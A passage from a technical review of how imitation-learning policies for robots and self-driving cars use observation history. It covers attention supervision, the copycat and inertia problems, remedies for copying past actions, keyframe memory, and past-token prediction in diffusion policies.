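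*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) includes a task designed to rule out the shortcut. Models trained to predict only the next token began to learn this task, but models trained to predict several tokens did better. The shortcut therefore does harm, but removing it does not make next-token training equal to multi-token training. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several methods that predict further ahead made next-token prediction significantly worse. The paper's own method, which predicts the network's next internal state instead, did well on the graph task.

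### Showing the network where to look

Attention supervision gives the network the missing signal directly. Yue and colleagues' method, AttentionTuner, works as follows:

1. An annotator marks memory pairs (p, q), meaning that the observation at step p matters for the action at step q. The junction task has one pair per demonstration, (1, 50).
2. For a demonstration of n steps, the program builds an n × n expert attention matrix E. The entry in row q and column p is 1 for each marked pair, and all other entries are 0.
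3. During training, it reads the matching matrix A of attention weights from one head in the transformer's first layer.
4. It computes a memory loss, the average over all entries of −[E log A + (1 − E) log(1 − A)].
5. It adds this to the usual negative log-likelihood, multiplied by a constant λ, which was 10 in all their experiments.

The policy needs the annotations only during training, not in rollouts. In the two-parameter model, the memory loss includes the term −ln a for the lamp, whose gradient in s is −0.98 at the starting point. After dividing by 50² entries and multiplying by λ, the gradient is still about −0.004, whereas the imitation loss alone gives zero. Attention can therefore move to the lamp before the readout is learned. Once attention is on the lamp, the gradient in w at the junction is −0.5 instead of −0.01.

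Annotating 10 per cent of the demonstrations worked about as well as annotating all of them, with success rates of 100 per cent on Mortar Mayhem and 99.8 per cent on Hallway. With 1 per cent annotated, the success rates averaged 80.3 and 96.7 per cent. With 0.1 per cent annotated, Hallway still reached 79.7 per cent, compared with 42.0 for five runs without annotations, but Mortar Mayhem reached only 23.0, hardly more than the 20.8 without annotations.

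Collecting more demonstrations also got the plain transformer past its plateaus. It needed 16,000 demonstrations of Mortar Mayhem instead of 4,000, and 10,000 of Hallway instead of 5,000. Annotating a demonstration took people two to three times as long as recording one, but at the measured speeds the 400 annotations for Mortar Mayhem would take about 14 hours, compared with about 167 hours for the 12,000 extra demonstrations. For Hallway, where annotating 5 per cent of the demonstrations was enough, the annotations would take about 2.5 hours and the extra demonstrations about 18.

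However, these estimates assume that people annotate accurately, and in the main experiments a computer program made the annotations. To imitate human mistakes, Yue and colleagues added random errors to the marked steps. In Mortar Mayhem, the benefit remained when the errors in p had a standard deviation of five steps, but it had disappeared at 20 steps. Hallway was more sensitive. Errors in p alone with a standard deviation of two steps lowered average success to 82 per cent, and errors of two steps or less in both p and q lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent.

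The method did not significantly help on Searing Spotlights. Once the lights are out, the agent can work out its position only from its starting point and every move since, so the annotation marks every earlier step. Training a head to attend to every step gives it almost no guidance. Spreading the pairs over several heads did not help either. Yue and colleagues suggest giving the policy a short stack of recent frames for this kind of memory.

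In Counting, the supervised runs consistently left the plateau, but their success rate was still only 6.5 per cent. The memory pairs indicate which rooms to look back at, but the policy must also work out whether the number of appearances is odd or even, and a single wrong door ends the episode. Frydenlund notes that this calculation, known as parity, is extremely difficult for transformers to learn.

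### Larger and pretrained models

Yue and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch in simple grid worlds. Vision-language-action models are far larger and have already learned many ways of retrieving information from their input in pretraining. This might shorten or remove the plateaus, but pretraining alone doesn't guarantee it, since the pretrained GPT-2 large did no better than the small models on Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs.

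The best evidence on model size comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, using 80 seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model never learned to answer in the required format, while the rest performed at least as well as random guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format.

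However, the larger model's runs split in the same way when the questions made up a smaller share of the data, and all 80 runs of the smaller model succeeded once the share exceeded 20 per cent. The larger model therefore needed less relevant data to learn reliably, but there was still a threshold. In a long demonstration with one decisive step, the relevant share is very small, and it is not known how large a pretrained policy would have to be for every seed to learn that step.

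## When the policy learns to copy past actions

When a policy learns to copy past actions, its loss falls quickly and stays low even on held-out demonstrations, so the loss gives no sign of the problem, as it would if it had stalled.

The shortcut exists because experts change what they are doing only occasionally. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 100 hours of simulated driving, the steering and acceleration commands hardly changed between consecutive steps 69 per cent of the time. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 20 steps and then drives for 80. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 transitions between these actions. In a rollout the car begins at rest, so a policy that follows this rule keeps waiting and never starts driving.

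A policy that used only the last action would learn how often each action follows it in the data. The driver waited again after 19 out of 20 "wait" actions, so after each "wait" the policy would set off with probability 0.05, whatever the colour of the light. If it sampled its actions, it would drive off on red in 62 per cent of rollouts (1 − 0.95^19), and if it always took the most probable action, it would never move.

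The copying rule has a loss of 3.97 nats per demonstration, or 0.04 per step, and three quarters of the total comes from the single step at which the driver sets off. A policy that read the traffic light correctly would have zero loss. But a network that is still learning to recognise the light, and misreads 3 per cent of the images, makes about three times as many mistakes as the copying rule.

### Cars that would not start

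Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called this the inertia problem. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, with no earlier frames. The speed input was enough to cause the problem, because stationary cars in the demonstrations nearly always stayed stationary at the next step. The network therefore associated low speed with no acceleration, and the car had difficulty restarting.

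"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew as the training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and on most tests the best policy was trained on only 10 hours. The paper attributes this to the extra hours containing mostly more of the same common behaviour.

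Adding a second output that had to predict the car's speed from image features reduced the problem. This led the network to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free road, and made it less dependent on the speed input. In dense traffic, success rose from 28 to 42 per cent in the training town and from 13 to 24 per cent in a new town with new weather, though some cars still got stuck.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the failure a causal explanation. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which predicts the driver's actions well but reverses cause and effect. The same network with the dashboard masked has to look at the road, and drives better.

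They tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks: a car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. For comparison, they replaced the action with noise or, in the Atari games, left the image unchanged. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policies given the previous action played worse despite a lower held-out loss. Wang and colleagues found similar results in driving. Their cloned policy predicted held-out actions better when it received the car's recent path, but needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30).

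The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed is a search for the inputs the policy should ignore:

1. Train one network with randomly chosen inputs switched off. A vector G of zeros and ones records which inputs are on, and the network receives G as well. With 14 inputs, as in the hopping task, the network contains 2^14 = 16,384 different policies.
2. Run the network in the environment with one choice of G and record the total reward.
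3. Fit a linear model that predicts reward from G, and use it to favour promising choices in the next run.
4. After enough runs, keep the most probable G.

If an expert is available, the search can replace rewards with the expert's answers in the states where the policies disagree most. On the hill and hopping tasks, the search with rewards found the correct inputs within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, each image was first compressed to 30 or 50 numbers. The method depends on each input number describing one thing. Mixing the inputs of the hill task together lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the search used rewards, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert answers. The method also needs one of these two sources, so it cannot work from recorded demonstrations alone.

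### The copycat problem

Wen and colleagues narrowed the explanation to one nuisance variable, the expert's previous action. They expected the policy to copy past actions when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the past ones are easy to infer from the policy's observations.

They looked for this copying in six simulated movement tasks, removing velocities and external forces from the observations but keeping joint positions. Each policy received the last two observations. They then trained a small network to predict the next action from only the previous nine actions, once on the expert's trajectories and once on the policy's rollouts. The prediction error was lower for the policy in all six tasks, by a factor of between 3.3 (HalfCheetah, a running robot) and 38 (Humanoid). The more predictable a policy was compared with its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's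 reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended, and some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

Copying is not the only possible cause of high predictability. Cloning with squared error averages out random variation in the expert's actions, so even a good policy may act more smoothly than its expert. A control experiment used policies cloned from the full current state, without history. These were also more predictable than the expert, by a factor of 4.4 on Reacher and 3.0 on HalfCheetah, almost the same as the history policies' 4.6 and 3.3. On Ant and Humanoid, however, the factors were only 1.9 and 1.1, against 10 and 38 with history. The evidence for copying is therefore much stronger on those two tasks. (The control is imperfect, because velocities in the full state also carry traces of the last action.)

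The average rewards show that copying does not always make history useless. The adversarial method in the table is a remedy described below.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Recurrent network | Adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | −311 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 367 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −75 | −54 | −10 |
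| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 190 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1250 | 1336 |

Policies given two observations had a higher average than those given one on five of the six tasks, although most of the policies stayed far below the expert. The recurrent network, which received the same observations in sequence, did worse than the ordinary network on four tasks and no better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the difference was within the spread between runs. This was despite its limited memory, which might be expected to discard unnecessary details such as the last action.

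### Why leaving out past actions is not enough

None of these policies received past actions as input. They could infer them, because an action changes what the agent observes next. Two successive joint positions give a velocity, which depends on the force the robot has just applied. Two camera frames show whether a car has moved, and a speed reading gives much the same information with a single frame. In general, if some function g satisfies

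a_{t−1} ≈ g(o_{t−1}, o_t)

then a network that can compute g can also copy the last action.

One also cannot simply delete every observation that reveals past actions, because the policy often needs those observations for other reasons. In the keyframe experiments, for example, the single-frame policy completed far fewer routes when it did not receive the car's speed as an input.

A gentler option is to blank out past observations at random during training. Wen and colleagues found that this lowered the reward on five of their six tasks. Chuang and colleagues found that it made almost no difference in simulated driving in dense traffic, where about 36% of drives succeeded with it and 34% without it.

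### Mistaken causes or unfamiliar inputs

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. De Haan and colleagues had called the previous state and action a confounder, meaning a common cause of the current state and the expert's current action. But in their experiments the learner's data included the previous state and action. Confounding would require

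P(a_t | do(s_t)) ≠ P(a_t | s_t)

so that the expert would respond differently to a state that someone had set by hand than to the same state when it arose naturally. If the learner observes everything relevant, the two probabilities are equal. A sufficiently flexible policy, with unlimited data covering every situation, would then learn the expert's rule by ordinary cloning.

On this account, the policy copies past actions because its data or network is limited, and feedback makes the copying worse. The policy will make some mistakes, and if it relies on a feature that its own actions influence, one mistake makes the next more likely. For example, if a car brakes when it shouldn't, the policy is more likely to brake again at the next step because the car has just braked.

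The traffic-light example shows how this leads to covariate shift. Each demonstration contains one step at which the light has just turned green and the car is still waiting. If the policy fails to set off at that step, the car is then waiting at a light that was already green at the previous step. No demonstration contains this situation, because the driver always left at once. The network has to extrapolate, and in most of its training examples with a stationary car, the driver waits.

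Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. T is the length of an episode, and ε is the policy's error rate on the expert's states.

- In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's rule exactly. Collecting more data and using a flexible network is enough.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, it cannot, but the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of plain cloning is then at most T·C·u·ε, where u limits how much one mistake can cost the expert to put right. With a simulator, one can measure where the policy goes and give more weight to the demonstrated states it visits most. This removes C from the bound without asking the expert for new labels.
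- In the hard regime, the policy reaches states the expert never visited. The bound grows with T²·ε, and the learner needs more help from the expert.

To support their view, they applied plain cloning to seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert trajectories each. On five of the tasks, its reward was within the expert's margin of error. On the other two, Hopper and Walker2d, it earned 92 and 97 per cent of the expert's reward. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

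This is good evidence that showing the policy a past action is not enough to make cloning fail. It does not establish whether cloning works with cameras and human drivers, where the expert may respond to something the data does not record. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause of this kind would make the policy perform poorly even with unlimited data.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) accepts that these experiments have no explicit unobserved confounder, but models the misleading correlation as if it came from one, such as the hazard that made the driver brake. Bo and Ghassami distinguish how the expert would act if someone set the state from how the policy will behave in an environment that differs from the training data. A policy can fail in the new environment even when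 the training data are enough to determine how the expert would act.

Researchers can distinguish the two accounts by enlarging both the network and the dataset, and including demonstrations of recovery from mistakes. If copying disappears, the earlier policy had too little capacity or its training data covered too few situations. If the policy's error at the moments when the expert changes action levels off above zero as the network and dataset grow, the expert was probably using information the learner could not see, or acting at random.

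A more direct test requires the expert. One could switch on the brake light while the road is clear, ask the driver what to do, and compare the answer with what drivers did in demonstrations with identical inputs. A difference would indicate confounding. If the two agree but the policy brakes anyway, the policy has failed to learn a rule that was in the data. If the demonstrations contain no such case, the problem is coverage.

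Existing results do not show which explanation is correct. Codevilla and colleagues' cars got stuck more often when trained on more data, but the extra data lacked variety and the expert knew the exact positions of other vehicles. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) removed the data limit by generating new simulated demonstrations throughout training. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state still failed almost completely on two robot tasks. Scarce data cannot explain that failure, but the scripted experts followed plans that the current state did not reveal, so these policies also lacked information that the expert had. Park and Levine still list it as a puzzle of behavioural cloning that giving a policy access to history can make it worse.

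### Removing information about past actions

Several methods try to keep the useful part of the history while discarding the past action. Wen and colleagues used adversarial training. An encoder E turns the observations into features e, and a second network F predicts the expert's action from them. A third network, the adversary D, tries to recover the previous action from the same features, and E learns to make this difficult:

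min over E, F and max over D of  L(F(e), a_t) + λ · KL(p(e) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1})

L is the prediction error. The middle term limits the total information in e by keeping its distribution close to a standard Gaussian.

The adversary D also receives the current action a_t. Successive actions are similar, so removing everything about the previous action would remove much of what F needs to predict the current one. With a_t as an input to D, the encoder is trained to remove only the information about the previous action that a_t does not already provide.

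The method improved average reward over plain history cloning on all six tasks, most of all on Hopper, where the reward rose from 293 to 1,086. A version without the middle term reached 683 on Hopper, but choosing policies by their error in predicting the next action on test data would have favoured plain cloning, because this version's error was more than ten times as high.

Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement from the method on images. When Chuang and colleagues tried it in the CARLA driving simulator, it did slightly worse than plain history cloning. They attribute this to the difficulty of adversarial training with such large inputs.

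Their method, residual action prediction, splits the policy into two modules. A memory module receives the history and learns to predict the change in action, r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}. A policy module receives the current image and the memory module's internal features, m_t, and predicts the action itself. The policy module's training signal cannot alter the memory module, so it cannot push it back towards copying past actions.

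Predicting the change is a way to maximise what m_t reveals about the current action beyond the previous one. Once the previous action is known, a_t and r_t determine each other, so

I(m_t; a_t | a_{t−1}) = H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m_t, a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m_t)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. Predicting r_t better from m_t lowers the second term and so raises a lower bound on the quantity of interest.

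In dense traffic, without the car's speed as an input, this policy completed 52 of 100 drives in the training town, compared with 34 for plain history cloning, 42 for keyframe reweighting and 13 for a single-frame policy. Chuang and colleagues also took cases where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to drive, and replaced every past frame with the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The plain history policy switched from driving to stopping in 41 per cent of these cases, compared with 16 per cent for the new method. This is a useful test for copying because it needs no rollouts.

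In one control experiment, they trained the memory module to predict the previous action, which it was supposed to discard, and the policy still completed 47 drives. Much of the improvement over 34 may therefore come from giving the current image its own path through the network, rather than from removing information about past actions.

*Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the adversary with a direct penalty. The paper defines harmful leakage as any dependence between the imitator's action and the expert's previous action that remains once the expert's current action is known. It measures this leakage with a kernel method, which compares similarities between samples and needs no second network. The loss is the negative log-likelihood plus α times this measure.

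The experiments compared the methods in nine settings. Eight used simulated robots with two or four past observations, and one used driving images processed by a fixed, pretrained network. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Plain history cloning | Residual prediction | Adversarial | Leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 observations | 47.7 | 32.6 | 36.9 | 58.4 |
| Walker2d, 2 observations | 53.0 | 15.8 | 63.1 | 79.8 |
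| HalfCheetah, 2 observations | 74.1 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| Ant, 4 observations | 64.4 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| Driving, 3 observations | 52.5 | 25.3 | 57.1 | 72.9 |

The penalty had the highest average in all nine settings, though its lead on Ant with four observations was negligible. The adversarial method beat plain cloning in five settings and lost in four. Residual prediction, which had done best in Chuang and colleagues' driving tests, was worse than plain cloning in all nine. Each method has done best in the experiments of the people who proposed it, but the driving tasks and image processing differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

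The penalty also depends heavily on α. The value that removed the most leakage did not give the best policy, and Seo and colleagues chose α by comparing rollout scores. They regard choosing it from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

The penalty causes a further problem if the expert acts partly at random. Suppose a game player repeats the last key with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the only other key. A perfect imitator does the same, so its action depends on the previous key even given the key the player actually pressed next. The penalty would treat this dependence as leakage and push the policy away from the correct behaviour. This conflict does not arise with a deterministic expert, because a perfect imitator always takes the same action as the expert.

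### Diffusion policies can have the opposite problem

Most of this work used policies that predict a single best action by regression. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether diffusion policies copy as well. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, and compared its error on held-out expert demonstrations with its error on the policy's rollouts:

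action predictability ratio = error on the expert's actions / error on the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are, which suggests copying.

On three simulated robot-arm tasks, regression policies had ratios above 1, as the earlier work would suggest. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1. By this measure, their actions depended on the previous action roughly 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did, even though the policies received 16 steps of history.

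Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of the past. A low ratio alone does not prove this, since a policy that samples its actions can also be hard to predict because it switches between several reasonable ways of doing the task. A high ratio is ambiguous too, because a robot that is stuck for some other reason may repeat the same action indefinitely. Stronger evidence is that when they trained the policies to predict past actions along with future ones, the ratio rose to about the expert's level and success rates improved.

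If a policy's ratio is far below 1, methods that suppress past-action information would probably make the problem worse, so the ratio is worth measuring in a few rollouts before choosing a remedy. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) instead gives a vision-language-action model a compressed record of executed actions to indicate how far the task has progressed.

Knowing how far a task has progressed can also become a shortcut, a concern that *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) raises about robot policies with memory. In the junction task, the agent could work out when to turn by counting steps, but not which way to turn.

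## Choosing the history input, the architecture and the amount of data

The rule a policy learns also depends on how it receives the past. It can receive a window of past frames, a running summary of the whole episode, a few selected frames, or a written record of what has happened.

| History input | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of frames | Full detail within the window, including motion if the frames are close together | Everything older, and brief events between widely spaced frames | Training time and memory grow with the number of frames |
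| Recurrent or state-space summary | Anything since the start that training has taught it to store | Whatever did not help to lower the training loss | Small at each step, but training has to run through whole episodes |
| Selected keyframes | Complete images of a few moments | Motion, and any event the detector misses | A vision-language model has to check the camera images during the rollout |
| Language memory | Events and counts over many minutes | Exact positions and anything else that is hard to put into words | A language model has to run alongside the policy |

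A window of past frames is the simplest option, but it soon makes training slow. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a policy for a robot that searched drawers for a key. Training took 9.95 hours with the current images alone and 21.67 hours with five earlier frames added. To reach 25 seconds into the past with five frames, they had to space the frames five seconds apart.

A recurrent summary has a fixed size, so an old event takes up no more room than a recent one. Several recent robot policies use Mamba, a state-space model, which updates its state by

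h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

where x_t encodes the new observation. A_t and B_t depend on x_t, so the network can learn to change its state a lot when something important happens and very little the rest of the time.

MEM, the system from Torne and colleagues that handled fifteen-minute kitchen tasks, combines a written summary of earlier events with a short window of recent observations. A high-level model takes the goal and its own previous summary, then generates the next instruction and an updated summary. A low-level model outputs the movements based on that instruction and the window. It needs the window because, as Sobol Mark and colleagues point out, a memoryless low-level policy cannot complete an instruction that itself requires memory.

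### How few histories the demonstrations cover

Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that policies that take history as input do badly mainly because of poor coverage. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with context length, up to b^k for k steps if each step can produce b distinguishable observations. Operators mostly perform the task well, and their demonstrations contain only a small, fairly uniform part of these histories. After one mistake, the policy's history may be unlike any in the data, even if the current image looks familiar.

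If the policy in the junction task wastes each step with probability 0.02, it reaches the junction late in 63 per cent of rollouts (1 − 0.98^49). In those rollouts its history matches no demonstration, but its view of the junction is the same as in every demonstration.

Their main evidence is the seven-digit password experiment, in which extra training to count button presses lowered the policy's score from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. The score is the average share of buttons pressed in the right order, not the share of passwords entered correctly. In rollouts, the accuracy of the count predicted from the policy's features fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Guessing among the seven possible counts would give 14 per cent.

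The policy had evidently learned to read the count from expert histories in a way that did not work on its own histories. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, rather than the architecture or the training objective. But the demonstrations were the same with and without the extra loss, so the experiment does not show that more varied histories would have solved the problem.

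They also found that the length of the action chunk affects what a policy learns from its history. They trained policies to predict either 10 or 50 actions at a time, then trained a classifier to predict the number of presses from each policy's internal features. The classifier did well on expert demonstrations for both policies. On rollouts, its error was 7.2 times as large as on demonstrations for the 10-action policy, which is close to chance, and 2.9 times as large for the 50-action policy. Predicting 50 actions probably requires the policy to represent where it is in the password, because the chunk covers more of what comes next.

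Executing long chunks also reduces drift, but that cannot fully explain their benefit, because a policy that predicted 50 actions and executed only 10 before predicting again still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10. Chunk length made little difference to a policy that received the true count as an input.

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that resembles the junction task. An agent starts at position 0 and has to reach either −1 or +1 at step L. It sees which target is correct only once, at a random step. Policies that received the full history succeeded less often as L grew, and beyond some point more demonstrations hardly seemed to help. This fits the coverage argument, because more expert demonstrations add few histories that contain mistakes. Stalled training could also produce the same result.

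### Selecting keyframes

If most possible histories differ only in unimportant details, one remedy is to remove those details from the input. Sobol Mark and colleagues do this in their method, Big Picture Policies:

1. A person writes a yes-or-no question for the task, such as whether the robot hand has just picked up a mug.
2. During the episode, a vision-language model answers the question once a second, by comparing the current wrist-camera image with the previous one.
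3. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that frame as a keyframe.
4. The policy receives the current observation and the keyframes found so far.

If φ(o_t) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the keyframes are the steps

K = {t : φ(o_t) = 1 and φ(o_{t−1}) = 0}

so a run of several yeses produces only one keyframe. The model they used, Gemini 3 Pro, took three to five seconds to answer. They therefore hid each keyframe from the policy during training until three seconds after the event, so that it would learn to act with the same delay.

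In the junction task, the lamp would be the only keyframe. The policy would receive the same input at the junction whether it arrived on time or late, and the demonstrations would cover that input completely.

They compared four types of policy on a two-armed robot. The policies with a window and those with past-token prediction (explained below) received the same evenly spaced frames.

| Task | Keyframes | Past-token prediction | Window of frames | Current observation |
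|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 60.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Unstack and restack three pieces | 56.0 | 52.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 53.6 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The first three rows are success rates in per cent. The stacking row gives the average percentage of the task completed, and keyframes and past-token prediction each succeeded fully in only 2 of 18 attempts. Without stacking, the average success rate is 52.8 per cent with keyframes and 25.0 per cent with past-token prediction.

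The memoryless policies often lost track of the task, for example by opening and closing the same drawer repeatedly. The policies given a window of frames missed grasps, stalled after opening a drawer, and sometimes made the movement for dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper. Most failures of the keyframe policies came from situations missing from the demonstrations, such as a key dropped inside a drawer. A few came from the detector, which sometimes classified a drop with an empty gripper as successful or produced its output too late.

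The keyframe method took 12.84 hours to train on the drawer task, 41 per cent less than the window method. But it needs a suitable question for every task, and its memory fails whenever it misses an event or gets an answer late. On the mug task, replacing the detected keyframes with the first frame of the episode raised success from 60 to 70 per cent.

More data can reduce the advantage of keyframes. Sobol Mark and colleagues collected 900 demonstrations of the mug task and used 200 of them for the main comparison. As they added more, the policy with a window at first got worse, perhaps because the new demonstrations contained more varied behaviour. With enough demonstrations, it caught up with the keyframe policy.

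### When a plain window is enough

Agarwal and colleagues trained nearly 200 diffusion policies on five simulated tasks and came to a more favourable view of plain windows. For each task, they trained with the number of demonstrations that people would typically collect, and with half and twice that number. The results below are for their best architecture.

| Task | Demonstrations | Longest context | Result with long contexts |
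|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | No drop at any amount of data |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Drop with 50, not significant with 200 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Drop with 80, smaller with more data |
| Push a block away and back | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Poor with 24, acceptable from 48 |
| Carry a brick away and back | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Good with 12, better with more |

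The first three tasks do not need a long memory, so a longer context could not help and might hurt. In the last two, the robot has to remember which side the object came from, and success rose considerably with context length when there was enough data.

How the history enters the network also mattered. Their policies denoise actions with either a U-Net (a convolutional network) or a transformer. The usual U-Net design, FiLM, joins the features of all past frames into one long vector and uses it to scale and shift the U-Net's internal signals. Cross-attention keeps the features of each time step separate, so the U-Net can select the relevant ones. A FiLM policy grew from about 89 million parameters at a context length of 2 to 235 million at 80, while a cross-attention policy had 151 million at every length.

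The two U-Nets did about equally well with short contexts. With long contexts and few demonstrations, the one with cross-attention did better, but the difference shrank as the data increased. The low-data result held when the U-Nets had similar numbers of parameters. The transformer also uses cross-attention, but it failed in many of the simulated tests even though Agarwal and colleagues gave it more layers and denoising steps, so cross-attention alone does not ensure good performance.

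They suggest that the failures earlier papers blamed on long contexts came partly from this kind of transformer and from testing with too little data.

To find out what goes wrong, they divided success on the two return tasks into two parts. Manipulation completion is the share of rollouts in which the robot moves the object to the centre and then to either side. Contextual success is the share of those rollouts in which it chooses the correct side:

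contextual success = task success / manipulation completion

With 24 demonstrations of the pushing task, the long-context policies often failed to complete the manipulation, but they usually chose the correct side when they did. Agarwal and colleagues infer that these policies fail mainly because they have not learned to handle the object well. This also helps to explain why the grasping task needed less data. The policies gripped the brick more than a centimetre from its centre on average, and still succeeded because a grasp tolerates such errors.

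The failed grasps in Sobol Mark and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Dashora and colleagues also sorted the failures of policies that received evenly spaced past frames by cause. All the failures in lifting an unbalanced bar were control errors, as were half of those in opening a drawer. But all the failures in a task that required counting five cubes were memory errors, so the explanation does not hold for every task.

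Contextual success also leaves out every rollout in which the manipulation failed. It therefore misses cases where a robot fumbles because it has lost track of the stage it is in, as in the short-context grasping rollouts, and counts them as manipulation failures.

The two groups' results disagree most directly on the marshmallow task. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a policy with a plain window on 250 demonstrations, and it succeeded 25 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the task to their own robot and trained on 100 demonstrations, with a context length of 92 and no frame selection. They reported high success rates in 20 trials per architecture.

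Architecture probably doesn't explain this difference, because all three of Agarwal and colleagues' designs, including the transformer, performed similarly, though they noticed that the transformer moved less smoothly and often grasped again unnecessarily. The two studies also differed in their robots, cameras, operators and history windows. Sobol Mark and colleagues used four past frames spaced three seconds apart, whereas Agarwal and colleagues used a continuous sequence.

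Each of Agarwal and colleagues' results comes from a single training run. In simulation, they tested every saved checkpoint and reported the best one. Their error bars reflect the 200 trials per policy but not the variation between training runs, which was very large in some of Yue and colleagues' memory tasks. The broad effect of more data appears across several tasks and context lengths, so it is more reliable than any single comparison.

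### Predicting past actions

Another approach keeps the window and changes what the policy has to predict. Past-token prediction, which Torne and colleagues proposed for diffusion policies in 2025, is a recipe with several parts:

1. Train an image encoder as part of a policy that sees only two frames but predicts many future actions.
2. Freeze the encoder and store its features for every frame in the demonstrations.
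3. Train the rest of the policy on a long window of these features, to predict the actions the expert took during the window as well as the future ones.
4. In rollouts, optionally sample several predictions and execute the one whose past actions best match what the robot actually did.

The policy does not receive past actions as input, so it has to infer them from the frames. This encourages it to use the whole window even when the next action seems predictable without it. Storing the features also saves time. In one comparison, this training method matched the performance of ordinary training in a fifth of the time.

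Torne and colleagues tested the recipe on six simulated tasks, using 16 past steps by default. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past actions predicted | Regression, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 31 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 78 |
| Tool hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 40 |
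| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 51 |
| Long two-arm task | 28 | 20 | 98 | 100 |
| Long square task | 12 | 3 | 93 | 89 |

Only the last two tasks were designed to require a long memory. On these, predicting past actions raised the diffusion policies' success rates from 20 to 98 per cent and from 3 to 93 per cent. But policies trained by regression with the same history achieved 100 and 89 per cent without predicting past actions. The frames and demonstrations were therefore sufficient, and something specific to the diffusion policies must have caused their failure. This supports Agarwal and colleagues' suspicion of the architecture, since Torne and colleagues used the diffusion transformer that did badly in Agarwal's tests.

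On four tasks with real robots, the recipe succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 15 per cent for policies without history. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it helped on some of their tasks but not others, and suggest that the benefit depends on whether past actions reveal the state of the task. In the stacking puzzle, the robot's past movements show which pieces it has already placed. In the drawer search, the robot pulls its arm back the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grip the handle, so the movement does not show whether it has checked the drawer.

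The original diffusion policy code already predicted past actions, as did all of Agarwal and colleagues' main policies. Removing this prediction worsened performance at long contexts on two tasks with the usual amount of data, but made little difference with half as much. The optional check in rollouts made almost no difference for them either (176 successes instead of 175 in 200 trials on one task, 190 instead of 188 on another).

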